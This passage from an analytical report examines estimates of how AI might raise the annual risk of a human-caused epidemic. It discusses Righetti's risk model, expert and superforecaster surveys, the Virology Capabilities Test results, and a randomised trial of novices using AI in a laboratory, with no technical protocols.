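The three groups together now produce 0.057 capable attackers a year, or one every 18 years instead of one every 120. With a take-off probability of 20%, the chance of an epidemic is about 1.1% a year. The median of Righetti's simulations is 1.05%, with a 90% credible interval of 0.15% to 12.75%. If the simulated values are roughly lognormal, their mean is about 2.6%, compared with about 0.35% in the baseline.

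The scenario and baseline estimates share most of their uncertainty. If the true take-off probability is high, for instance, both are too low. The overlap between the scenario's interval and the baseline's, which runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. Righetti puts the increase at about 1 percentage point, with a range of 0.1 to 10.

STEM graduates account for two thirds of the increase. The risk from PhDs doubles, but their share of the total falls from about three quarters at baseline to about a fifth in the scenario.

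This shift also explains why the risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people. In the simulations, that number rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises sevenfold. (Calculating the number of people by hand gives a rise of about ninefold.) Nearly all the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers much less likely than PhDs to attempt an attack. The share of capable people who have PhDs falls from 16% to under 4%, so the average capable person is less dangerous.

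### How much of the increase a trial would measure

Each row in the table below adds one of Righetti's changes to those in the rows above. The laboratory trial would measure only the first change, the effect on STEM graduates.

| Change | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises to 40% | 0.59% |
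| Others' laboratory success rises to 1% | 0.69% |
| STEM graduates' intent doubles | 1.03% |
| Others' intent doubles | 1.14% |

Righetti reasons that an AI system good enough to teach graduates would also help PhDs, though by a smaller factor. That is plausible, but a trial with graduates can't show whether the factor for PhDs is two. His explanation of the changes doesn't cover the tenfold rise for everyone else.

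If intent stays at its baseline values, the annual probability rises to only about 0.7%. The doubling of intent, an untested assumption about behaviour, therefore accounts for nearly half of the increase. But without any gain in ability, doubling intent would raise the annual probability only from 0.16% to 0.20%, because so few of the extra people who tried could succeed.

The argument for the doubling is that more people would attempt an attack if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. One could argue for a larger effect. With AI, a STEM graduate in the model is about half as likely to succeed in the laboratory as a PhD without it, but only a fifth as likely to try. If graduates were half as likely to try, the annual probability would be above 2%. Righetti also leaves PhDs' intent unchanged, although their chance of success doubles. Doubling their intent too would make the annual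 probability about 1.4%.

There are also reasons to expect no change. People act on what they believe about their chances, and would-be attackers may not know or trust the results of a laboratory trial. By some accounts, laboratory work became easier after about 2000, yet ideologically motivated attempts with unconventional weapons declined. Righetti's reviewers disagreed on this. One considered raising intent and decided it was too speculative, and two others raised the same concern. Another expected intent to rise in every group, perhaps most among STEM graduates.

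### From three months in a trial to a success rate

Righetti adds the trial's 10 percentage points directly to the graduates' 1% rate of laboratory success, but the two figures apply to different groups. The trial's participants have three months and a cash incentive to keep going. The 1% is an average over everyone who starts, including the two thirds who, on his persistence curve, give up before three months.

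An 11% success rate among all starters would require about a third of those who last three months or more to succeed. If AI instead raised the success rate by 10 percentage points only for people who lasted that long, the overall rate would rise from 1% to about 4%. The annual probability of a human-caused epidemic would then be about 0.7%, even with intent doubled.

This correction may be too large. An AI system that helps so much in three months would probably help more over a year, and early progress might persuade people to continue. Righetti notes that AI would have to help people who now stop after three to six months, because few novices last longer. A year-long trial that recorded when people gave up would provide better evidence for this factor than the trial he describes.

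The planning threshold, by contrast, doesn't change any number in the model. Operational success stays at 67% for PhDs and 26% for everyone else. Novices who succeed in the laboratory with AI would be less exceptional than those in the baseline, which should lower their operational success rate, but help with planning should raise it. Righetti assumes that the two effects roughly cancel.

The result is moderately sensitive to the operational rate assumed for STEM graduates and others. If that rate fell to 20%, which is his estimate for novices in general, the annual probability would be 0.9%. If help with planning raised it to 50%, the annual probability would be nearly 2%.

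### Deaths and their value in dollars

The median of Righetti's simulations rises from 2,000 expected deaths a year to 14,000, with a 90% credible interval of 1,200 to 305,000. Multiplying the central values instead gives about 28,000. As in the baseline, the difference is probably because his figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is a mean, while the published result is a median. With a median toll of 1 million, the product is about 11,000, much closer to his result. Using means throughout gives about 65,000 deaths a year.

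Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, in line with US government guidance, so the 12,000 additional deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion a year. He accepts that lower values are defensible for a worldwide estimate. At $3 million, which he marks as the preferred value in an appendix table, the deaths would be equivalent to $36 billion a year. Lost economic output would add about $570,000 per death, or $7 billion a year.

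The choice between medians and means matters more than either of these. With means, the increase is about 56,000 deaths, or roughly $490 billion at his original value per death. The choice also affects his comparison with OpenAI's safety framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The additional deaths meet that definition with either method, but the $100 billion estimate from medians falls short of "hundreds of billions".

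### Changing one factor or two

Righetti also ran simulations in which he varied only the STEM graduates' laboratory success, only their intent, or both, and kept everything else at the baseline. The last column is a hand calculation.

| Values for STEM graduates | Simulated deaths per year | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% success, intent of 0.03 per million) | About 2,000 | 0.16% |
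| Success of 10%, baseline intent | Under 10,000 | 0.44% |
| Baseline success, intent of 1 per million | Under 33,000 | 1.2% |
| Success of 10%, intent of 1 per million | Over 100,000 | 10% |

If STEM graduates become ten times as likely to succeed, the total risk rises less than threefold, because PhDs account for most of the baseline. If their intent rises 33-fold instead, the total rises about sevenfold. The two changes together multiply the risk from STEM graduates by about 330, and the PhDs' share of the total becomes negligible. Righetti concludes that a risk assessment could be far too low if it ignores the possibility that making an attack easier would also lead more people to attempt one.

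The combined case is extreme. An intent of 1 per million would mean 20 STEM graduates starting an attempt every year, compared with 0.6 in the baseline. It is at the very top of the range that the reviewing superforecasters thought credible.

These runs don't change PhDs' intent, but the sevenfold increase depends heavily on it. If PhDs were no more likely to try than STEM graduates are in the baseline, the annual probability would rise seventeenfold, from 0.05% to 0.92%. The absolute increase would hardly change, at 0.87 percentage points instead of 0.97, so it is more reliable than the factor of seven for a reader who doubts the estimate for PhDs.

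### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to make their own estimates with the model. He chose experts he could readily reach, but deliberately included some whose published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their answers in its survey, and Righetti didn't know their views. He paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400, and advised them to spend about five hours.

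The reviewers read a draft that explained his reasoning, then gave a low and a high value for each factor. After seeing the model's result for those values, they made a final estimate, which could differ from it. They also saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own. The instructions allowed two to four hours for the baseline but only about half an hour for the AI scenarios, so the reviewers probably gave much less thought to the effect of AI than to the baseline.

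| | Righetti | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| People who could succeed | 89,000 → 981,000 | 75,000 → 350,000 |
| Annual probability | 0.15% → 1.05% | 0.2% → 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 → 14,000 | 5,000 → 7,000 |

Righetti describes the reviewers' estimates as similar to his own, though somewhat lower for some results. That is fair for the levels, given how uncertain everyone was, but the reviewers expected AI to add much less risk. Their median probability rises by 0.4 percentage points, less than half of his increase, and their median for deaths rises by 2,000, a sixth of his. Their median probability triples while their median for deaths rises by less than 50%. This is possible because each median is taken separately, so a different reviewer may hold the middle estimate for each.

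The medians also do not show how widely the reviewers disagreed. One reviewer did not believe AI would solve the technical problems for a lone actor, while another thought its effect might be even stronger than others expected. A third thought the cost of equipment and materials would limit any increase. The median reviewer's range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the yearly probability and three for deaths.

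Across all eleven reviewers, the median probability rises from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. The summary of Righetti's report on GovAI's website presents both figures as his own conclusion. It also puts the effect at about 10,000 expected deaths, or $120 billion, a year, which implies $12 million per death instead of $8.75 million. Some of these numbers may come from an earlier draft.

The draft may have pulled the reviewers' estimates toward Righetti's. They gave quick estimates before reading his evidence on each factor. Comparing those with their final answers could have shown how far the draft moved them, but he doesn't report that comparison.

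Righetti acknowledges the problem and says he accepted some anchoring so that the reviewers would have more detailed information. He regards the review as a complement to the Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey, whose respondents made their forecasts without seeing his estimates or reasons. However, he co-authored that survey, and the five superforecasters took part in both.

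## A survey that asked how AI test results would change the risk

The 68 people who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's survey estimated the yearly probability of an epidemic directly, rather than building it up from factors as Righetti's reviewers did. They then estimated how that probability would change if AI achieved certain test results.

### The respondents and the question

Respondents answered the survey between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, which had early access to the results. Bridget Williams and twelve colleagues published the full study for the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025.

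The 46 experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of a research consortium for engineering biology, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and eight in laboratory biology alone. More than three quarters had a doctorate. The Institute invited the 22 superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

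This group of 46 specialists is much larger than the group of 14 in the 2022 tournament. But 38 of the 46 claimed expertise in biosecurity, and people often enter that field because they already think the danger is serious. A random sample of laboratory biologists might have given lower figures.

Every respondent estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to a secondary account of the study, an epidemic that caused $1 trillion in damage would also have counted, as in the Institute's later survey. If the 2025 question included this damage criterion, the 0.3% baseline covers more kinds of event than the Institute's summary suggests.

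The respondents then considered thirteen hypothetical test results. Some tests measure what an AI system can do alone, such as answering questions about laboratory problems. Others measure what people can do with its help, such as what share of non-experts manage to synthesise a virus. The second kind measures something closer to the harm, because a person would still have to act on a correct answer from the AI.

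In the Forecasting Research Institute's memo, the first quarter of 2026 is when AI achieves these results. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, an Institute announcement with nearly the same text, it is when someone performs the evaluation. Under the memo's wording, the skill is new in early 2026, and attackers have less than three years to use it before the end of 2028. Under the announcement's wording, AI might have had the skill for some time before anyone tested it.

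### What the two groups answered

In the best-known scenario, respondents had to suppose that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The test consists of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it.

The table gives the median annual probability for each group. The combined scenario assumes that AI helps 10% of non-experts synthesise a virus, draws up plausible attack plans and lets non-experts obtain restricted genetic material 90% of the time.

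| Assumed result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches a top team on the VCT | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Combined scenario | 2.3% | 3% |

The superforecasters' medians and the whole last row come from the same secondary account as the $1 trillion criterion, not from the Forecasting Research Institute's own summaries. The Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts', which is true of the combined scenario, where both medians rise nearly eightfold. But on the VCT result, the experts' median rises fivefold while the superforecasters' doesn't quite double, so the 0.7% figure warrants some caution.

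If the 0.7% is right, the superforecasters thought good test answers would raise the risk much less than practical success would. Biologists have a reason to take troubleshooting more seriously. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study who works at the pandemic prevention nonprofit SecureBio, told TIME that safety experts have long seen it as a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups. A superforecaster could accept this and still doubt that an AI with a high score on written questions would help in the lab.

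The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a virus, slightly lower than the 1.5% for the VCT result. This is puzzling, since troubleshooting skill is dangerous mainly because it might help people succeed in the laboratory, and proof that they do succeed should be more alarming. The difference may be noise, as a few changed answers could move either median. Experts may also have reasoned that an AI system as good as a top team of virologists could help with much harder work than the task in the trial.

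The combined scenario produced the highest medians, although it assumes that only 10% of non-experts succeed in the laboratory. This fits a decomposition model, in which removing one obstacle does little while the others remain. The combined scenario is also the closest match to Righetti's scenario, which pairs a gain of 10 percentage points in laboratory success with satisfactory attack plans. His model has no direct counterpart to the VCT result, which writers more often compare with his estimate.

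### How far the experts disagreed

The Institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval for each median. This interval estimates how much the median might shift with a different sample of experts, so it is a poor guide to how much the experts disagreed. With 46 answers, the usual method puts the interval between roughly the 17th lowest and the 17th highest, so it would stay the same even if the 16 lowest answers fell to zero and the 16 highest rose to 50%.

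The Institute's later survey gives a better idea of how much the experts probably disagreed. Its median was also 0.3%, but in Parry and colleagues' data, a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, a 200-fold difference between the two thresholds. If opinions were similarly divided in the 2025 survey, the estimate depends far more on which expert is asked than on the VCT result.

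### A cause of the risk or a sign of it

The experts' median estimate was 1.2 percentage points higher given the VCT result. Some of that increase, and in principle all of it, may reflect faster AI progress in general rather than the danger of the tested skill.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI in general advances very fast. If it does, she puts the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 1.6%, and if it doesn't, at 0.16%. Her overall estimate is 0.1 × 1.6% + 0.9 × 0.16%, or about 0.3%. She also thinks AI has a 90% chance of matching the virologists by early 2026 if progress is fast, and a 1% chance otherwise. The probability that progress is fast, given that AI has matched them, is then

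(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 91%

and her estimate of the risk rises to 0.91 × 1.6% + 0.09 × 0.16%, or about 1.5%.

Her two estimates match the experts' medians, but she doesn't believe that skill at troubleshooting adds to the danger. She sees the test result only as a sign of fast progress, and she thinks the danger comes from whatever else that progress brings. If a company trained its model to fail the test and changed nothing else, she would leave her estimate at 1.5%.

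Another forecaster might give the same two numbers because he thinks troubleshooting is the main obstacle for would-be attackers. He would expect the company's change to remove most of the added risk. Both forecasters gave what statisticians write as P(epidemic | result), the chance of an epidemic given that one learns of the result. The company needs P(epidemic | do(result)), the chance if somebody brings about the result and changes nothing else, and the two forecasters disagree about that.

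Most experts' reasoning probably lay somewhere in between. An AI system that can find the fault in a failed experiment can probably also explain a protocol and help with planning, so the score is a sign of related skills that may themselves be dangerous. Fast progress could also bring better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks, which would lower the risk. The 1.2 points are the net result of these considerations.

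The answers contain hints in favor of each reading. The Institute reports that several other capabilities raised experts' risk estimates by a similar amount. If experts had considered separately how each skill could lead to an epidemic, their estimates would probably have varied more, so the similarity suggests that they treated several tests as signs of the same underlying progress. The higher medians for the combined scenario seem to support the causal reading, since an attacker needs all of those capabilities together. But three results are also stronger evidence of fast progress than one, so this support is weak.

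A survey could separate the two readings by also asking respondents how their estimates would change if AI achieved an equally surprising result in a field unrelated to biology, such as mathematics. Any rise would reflect what they infer from general progress. If a virology result raised their estimates more, the difference would be closer to the effect of biological skill.

The distinction between a cause of danger and a sign of it matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to remove a skill from its model. It matters little to someone who only wants to know how worried to be, because a reliable sign of danger deserves as much concern as a cause.

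### The safeguards result

The Institute also asked experts to estimate the risk if companies and governments put safeguards in place, assuming that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise a virus.

Under one measure, governments would require the most capable AI models to have closed weights, meaning that the developer keeps the model's files private. Anyone can copy a model with open weights and alter it, including its safeguards. Developers would also protect their models against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it normally refuses. Under the other measure, major economies would require companies that make custom synthetic DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and screen for suspicious orders. TIME reported in 2025 that no law required companies to screen the sequences they received.

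In the 50% scenario, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with both measures in place. That removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points the capability had added. In the 10% scenario, the median also came close to the baseline.

These safeguards should also lower the baseline risk, because screening obstructs people who don't use AI. With the safeguards in place, AI would therefore probably add more than the 0.1-point difference between the 0.3% baseline and the 0.4% estimate. If, hypothetically, the safeguards cut the baseline to 0.2%, AI would add 0.2 points, doubling the risk to 0.4%. Calculating AI's contribution would require the experts' estimate for a world with the safeguards but without the AI capability.

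The 0.4% is also a conditional forecast, and the adoption of safeguards can be a sign of other things that affect the risk. If every major economy has passed a screening law, governments are probably cooperating well and may be monitoring outbreaks better. An expert who reasoned this way would credit the safeguards with some of the benefit of that cooperation and monitoring. But governments may instead have acted because an attack nearly succeeded, which would suggest a higher risk.

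It is also unclear how well the measures would work. An expert who imagined jailbreak protection that almost never fails would give a lower risk estimate than one who imagined the protection companies have today. A closed-weights rule does little about a model whose weights developers have already released, because nobody can recall the copies.

Even so, the experts evidently did not think that capable AI makes a much higher risk unavoidable, and the median expert expected the right policies to remove most of the increase. The 0.4% estimate with safeguards would be easier to use if it applied to the VCT scenario, but it starts from the 1.25% for successful virus synthesis. TIME's account pairs it with the 1.5% for the VCT scenario, as if the two belonged together.

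### When respondents expected these results

Most experts thought the AI capabilities described in the survey would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median respondent expected AI to match a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) only after 2030.

In April 2025, about two months after the last survey answers came in, Donoughe's group at SecureBio released results showing that AI systems could already outperform virologists with PhDs on the test. OpenAI's o3, a language model, scored about 44%, while the virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to fit their own specialities.

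The survey's standard was based on teams of virologists, which makes it harder to meet than beating the average virologist, because team members can pool what they know. The Institute and SecureBio therefore compared o3 with five teams of virologists and concluded that it matched the best team. The Institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

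The median forecast for the VCT result was thus wrong by more than five years, even though the respondents had to look only a few months ahead. TIME treats this as a reason for scepticism about the survey. The error is a reason to doubt the respondents' knowledge of AI, on which their estimates of what a given AI capability would do partly depend. But it doesn't show that their risk estimates were too high. If they expected AI to progress slowly, their 0.3% baseline for 2028 assumed weaker AI than they should have expected, which would make it too low by their own reasoning.

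The error also makes it more likely that the conditional forecasts reflect general AI progress. Someone who expects a result in 2032 but is asked to assume it happens in early 2026 has to imagine AI six years ahead of her expectations. She would then expect AI to be more advanced by 2028 in many areas besides virology. A more surprising result would make her change more of her other expectations for 2028.

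Because the experts expected AI to match the virologists late, the chance of this happening in time also accounts for less of the 0.3% baseline. For an expert who gave the VCT result a 5% chance and agreed with both median risk estimates, the risk without that result would be about 0.24%.

Although the VCT result came early, the forecasts of 2030 to 2040 may still turn out to be reasonable for several of the other results, which concern non-experts' performance in a laboratory. A model can pass a written test years before it improves what non-experts achieve there.

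### Whether 1.5% became the current estimate

Perrigo's suggestion that the fivefold rise had already happened rests on a sound principle. Someone who would put the risk at 1.5% after learning of a certain result should put it at 1.5% once she learns of that result and nothing else.

The difficulty is the phrase "and nothing else". By the middle of 2025 the experts would have learned several other things.

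The experts would have learned what kind of AI system had passed the test. An expert who expected AI to match top virologists only in the 2030s probably imagined a system that could do much more than answer questions. When o3 passed, she could conclude either that AI was more advanced than she had thought or that the test was easier. The forecaster in the earlier example gave AI only a 1% chance of passing if general progress was not fast. If seeing o3 persuaded her that this chance had really been 20%, the result would be much weaker evidence of fast progress, and she would estimate the risk at 0.64% instead of 1.5%.

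The experts would also have learned how companies responded. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that their models were getting close to being able to help people make biological weapons, and Anthropic activated extra safeguards for a new Claude model. These safeguards resemble one of the measures that lowered the experts' estimates. But some experts may already have expected companies to respond this way, and the response would give them no reason to lower their estimates below 1.5%.

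AI also matched the virologists about a year earlier than in the survey's scenario, which set the date at early 2026. By 2028 attackers will therefore have had longer to use the skill, governments and companies will have had longer to prepare, and AI will probably have moved further beyond the level of the test. An expert who thinks mainly about AI's further progress should give an estimate above 1.5%.

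If AI has met two of the conditions, it would be wrong to add both increases to the baseline. In the example, the first result makes the forecaster 91% sure that progress is fast. A second, equally informative result makes her almost certain, but her estimate of the risk rises only from about 1.5% to 1.6%, because it already assumed that progress was probably fast. The increases can be added only if each result removes a separate obstacle, and even then the effects may multiply instead.

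People may also be bad at predicting how they would change their minds. In a questionnaire, the assumed result is the only new information, so it is natural to respond to it strongly. In real life, it arrives with many other developments, and a forecaster may not think about her old estimate. The Institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted.

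The closest available check suggests a smaller change. The Institute's next survey on the subject began after August 2025, when o3's result had been public for months. Its median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as before. The respondents were not necessarily the same people, and some may not have known about o3. But a median of 0.3% would be very surprising if specialists in general had raised their forecasts to 1.5%.

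Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Institute, was more cautious than the headlines, telling TIME that AI capabilities expected in the near term could meaningfully increase the risk. The survey supports this as a description of expert opinion at the start of 2025, since the median rose in both groups. The 1.5% is best read as the median expert's estimate for 2028 if AI matched top virologists far sooner than expected. An expert who now knows how that happened has good reasons to choose a different number.

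## Trials with novices, and how forecasters revised their numbers

When OpenAI's o3 outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025, nobody had tested on a large scale whether such a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran that test that summer, with o3 among the models participants could use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

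### Four successes against five

Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked without human help for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The laboratory had all the equipment and materials they needed, but they received only a goal for each task and had to work out how to reach it. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

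Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence, which imitates how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic code. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but because the numbers are so small, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially. With two more successes in the AI group, the ratio would have been 1.2.

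Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. But only 6.6% of people succeeded without AI. At that rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. So even if AI had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

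The result is more informative about large effects. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 by a hand calculation. The first of Righetti's two capability thresholds, a gain of 10 points, is outside that interval. However, his proposed trial would give science graduates more time (three months) and a harder task, and would let the control group use AI systems from 2023. The extra time might let AI help more, but the harder task and better-equipped control group would probably shrink the gain.

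### Pooling the tasks

Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They chose this analysis after the results came in, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. It suggests that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35).

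In the six-factor model, each number would apply only to laboratory success, and only among people with little training, so neither is a multiplier for the risk of an epidemic.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. On the easiest of the three core tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step with AI than without. That is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

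Based on the published percentages, about 14 people without AI completed one of the two harder core tasks, about nine completed the other, and five completed the whole sequence. With AI, the counts were about 12 and 14 for the same two tasks, and four for the whole sequence. AI may have helped more people succeed at some task without helping more of them complete the sequence, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

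In the same counts, 6.6% of people without AI managed both of the harder tasks. If success at one were independent of success at the other, only about 2% would have done so (18% times 12%). The figure was three times as high because able people tended to succeed at both. In his model, Righetti had to use his judgement to allow for a similar correlation between success inside and outside the laboratory.

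### Answers on paper

At about the same time, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with language models answered on-screen biology questions 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet.

That figure appears to be an odds ratio, and the 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is for the same ratio. Zhang and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high.

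On the VCT, novices averaged 5% without AI and 28% with it, while expert virologists averaged 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had much longer, which makes the comparison less impressive. The study was also small. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on programming tasks.

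AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of tasks, where participants scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Everyone had received the scientific paper on which the task was based, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper turned the task from finding information into interpreting it. If they are right, much of the gain on the other sets may have come from finding the right source. But participants in this part of the study also missed a section of their instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help.

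### Why knowledge and laboratory gains come apart

The two studies differed in their tasks and in the role of the user. Participants in both used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models can't explain the difference in results.

Much of laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and can't easily write down. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. Instructions for most techniques have been available for decades, so on this view finding them faster removes only a minor obstacle. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because videos can show movements instead of only describing them.

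A novice also has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. Experts write the questions in a test such as the VCT, so the questions already contain the relevant details in the right vocabulary. In the lab, a beginner has to supply those details. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, as saying that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to rate it less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

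Novices using AI also scored well below AI alone on the VCT, averaging 28% while o3 by itself scored about 44%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavy users did better than light users on the one task with enough successes to check.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the trial's chat transcripts, found that bad advice mattered more than the original results suggested. It examined part of one task that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far as having made the right choices. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed, which seemed to show that manual skill was the main obstacle. Using participants' notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues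 found that only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%.

The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice, because people who spotted the right plan may also have had more manual skill. The reanalysis still matters for forecasts, because if manual skill is the main barrier, smarter models will improve novices' results only slowly. If wrong advice is the main barrier, a repeat of the trial should show a larger gain, since Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

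### Whether the trial is too pessimistic or too optimistic about AI

Righetti, who built the six-factor model, was also a senior author of the trial. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, he says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

These trials could underestimate how much AI helps novices because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and because other people may build tools that make a model easier to use. Models also improve faster than trials can be run. Righetti counts four new frontier models that appeared during this one.

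On the other hand, the participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or avoid attention. They did each task separately and never had to combine the results into a complete project. Active Site also paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. 84% of them attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, whereas people give up much faster in Righetti's persistence curve.

The 6.6% success rate without AI does not show that Righetti's 1% baseline for science graduates is too low, because his figure covers a harder project and includes everyone who gives up early. He considers the new baseline valuable because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do, and because a later trial that finds a larger gain will be easier to interpret.

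### Who predicted the result

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. It then told the forecasters the results and surveyed 65 of the 77 again, three months after the first survey. The table gives the median forecasts for completing the core sequence.

| | Internet only | With AI | Second divided by first |
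|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were the furthest off, expecting novices without AI to succeed more than four times as often as the novices actually did. Of the 15 most accurate respondents across a dozen questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

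Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may help more than subject knowledge with a question like this, though they draw no firm conclusion from a single trial. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, and most beginners' attempts at something hard fail. Virologists mostly see people who learned with a teacher, and may have forgotten how hard the first steps were. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trial's organisers also expected far too much after consulting experts and running a pilot.

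The differences between the groups could partly be due to chance. None was statistically significant. The clearest difference, between virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success rate, had a p-value of 0.065.

The ranking of forecasters also depends on whether they are judged on the success rate or on the effect of AI. Virologists had the worst forecasts of how many novices would succeed, but their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, the same as the pooled estimate for the core sequence. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. This is only weak evidence in the virologists' favour, because a ratio of two medians may not match what any one virologist believed. Still, someone who wants to know the effect of AI should care more about the ratio than about the success rate itself.

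### The forecasts for 2028

In the first survey, the respondents' median estimate of the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, including accidental ones, was 0.3%. After they learned the trial's result, the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Of the 65 forecasters, 26 (40%) lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although Parry and colleagues write that most lowered theirs slightly. They also mention in a footnote that a chart shows 0.2% where readers of the text would expect 0.3%, apparently because the two figures come from different sets of respondents. The downward shift is therefore small, and its exact size is uncertain.

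A small shift is reasonable. The trial tested novices with models from mid-2025, but the forecast is for 2028, when attackers will have better models. The forecast also covers epidemics caused by states, skilled scientists and laboratory accidents, and a trial with undergraduates provides little evidence about those.

The range of answers narrowed more noticeably. The middle half ran from 0.005% to 1% in the first survey and was much narrower in the second. But by then the respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, and people often move toward a group's view whether or not it is right. The Institute can't tell how much of the narrowing came from this and how much from the trial.

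### What a larger gain would mean

The Institute also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median probability of an epidemic in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. These medians start from 0.3%, not the revised 0.2%, so one can't simply add the increases to the newer figure.

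A fivefold gain in the laboratory would only about double the total risk if novices account for a minority of it. For example, if novices made up a third of the baseline and their risk rose fivefold while everything else stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. In Righetti's model, people without a biology PhD make up about a quarter of the baseline. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and some of the increase may reflect the general AI progress that such a result would imply.

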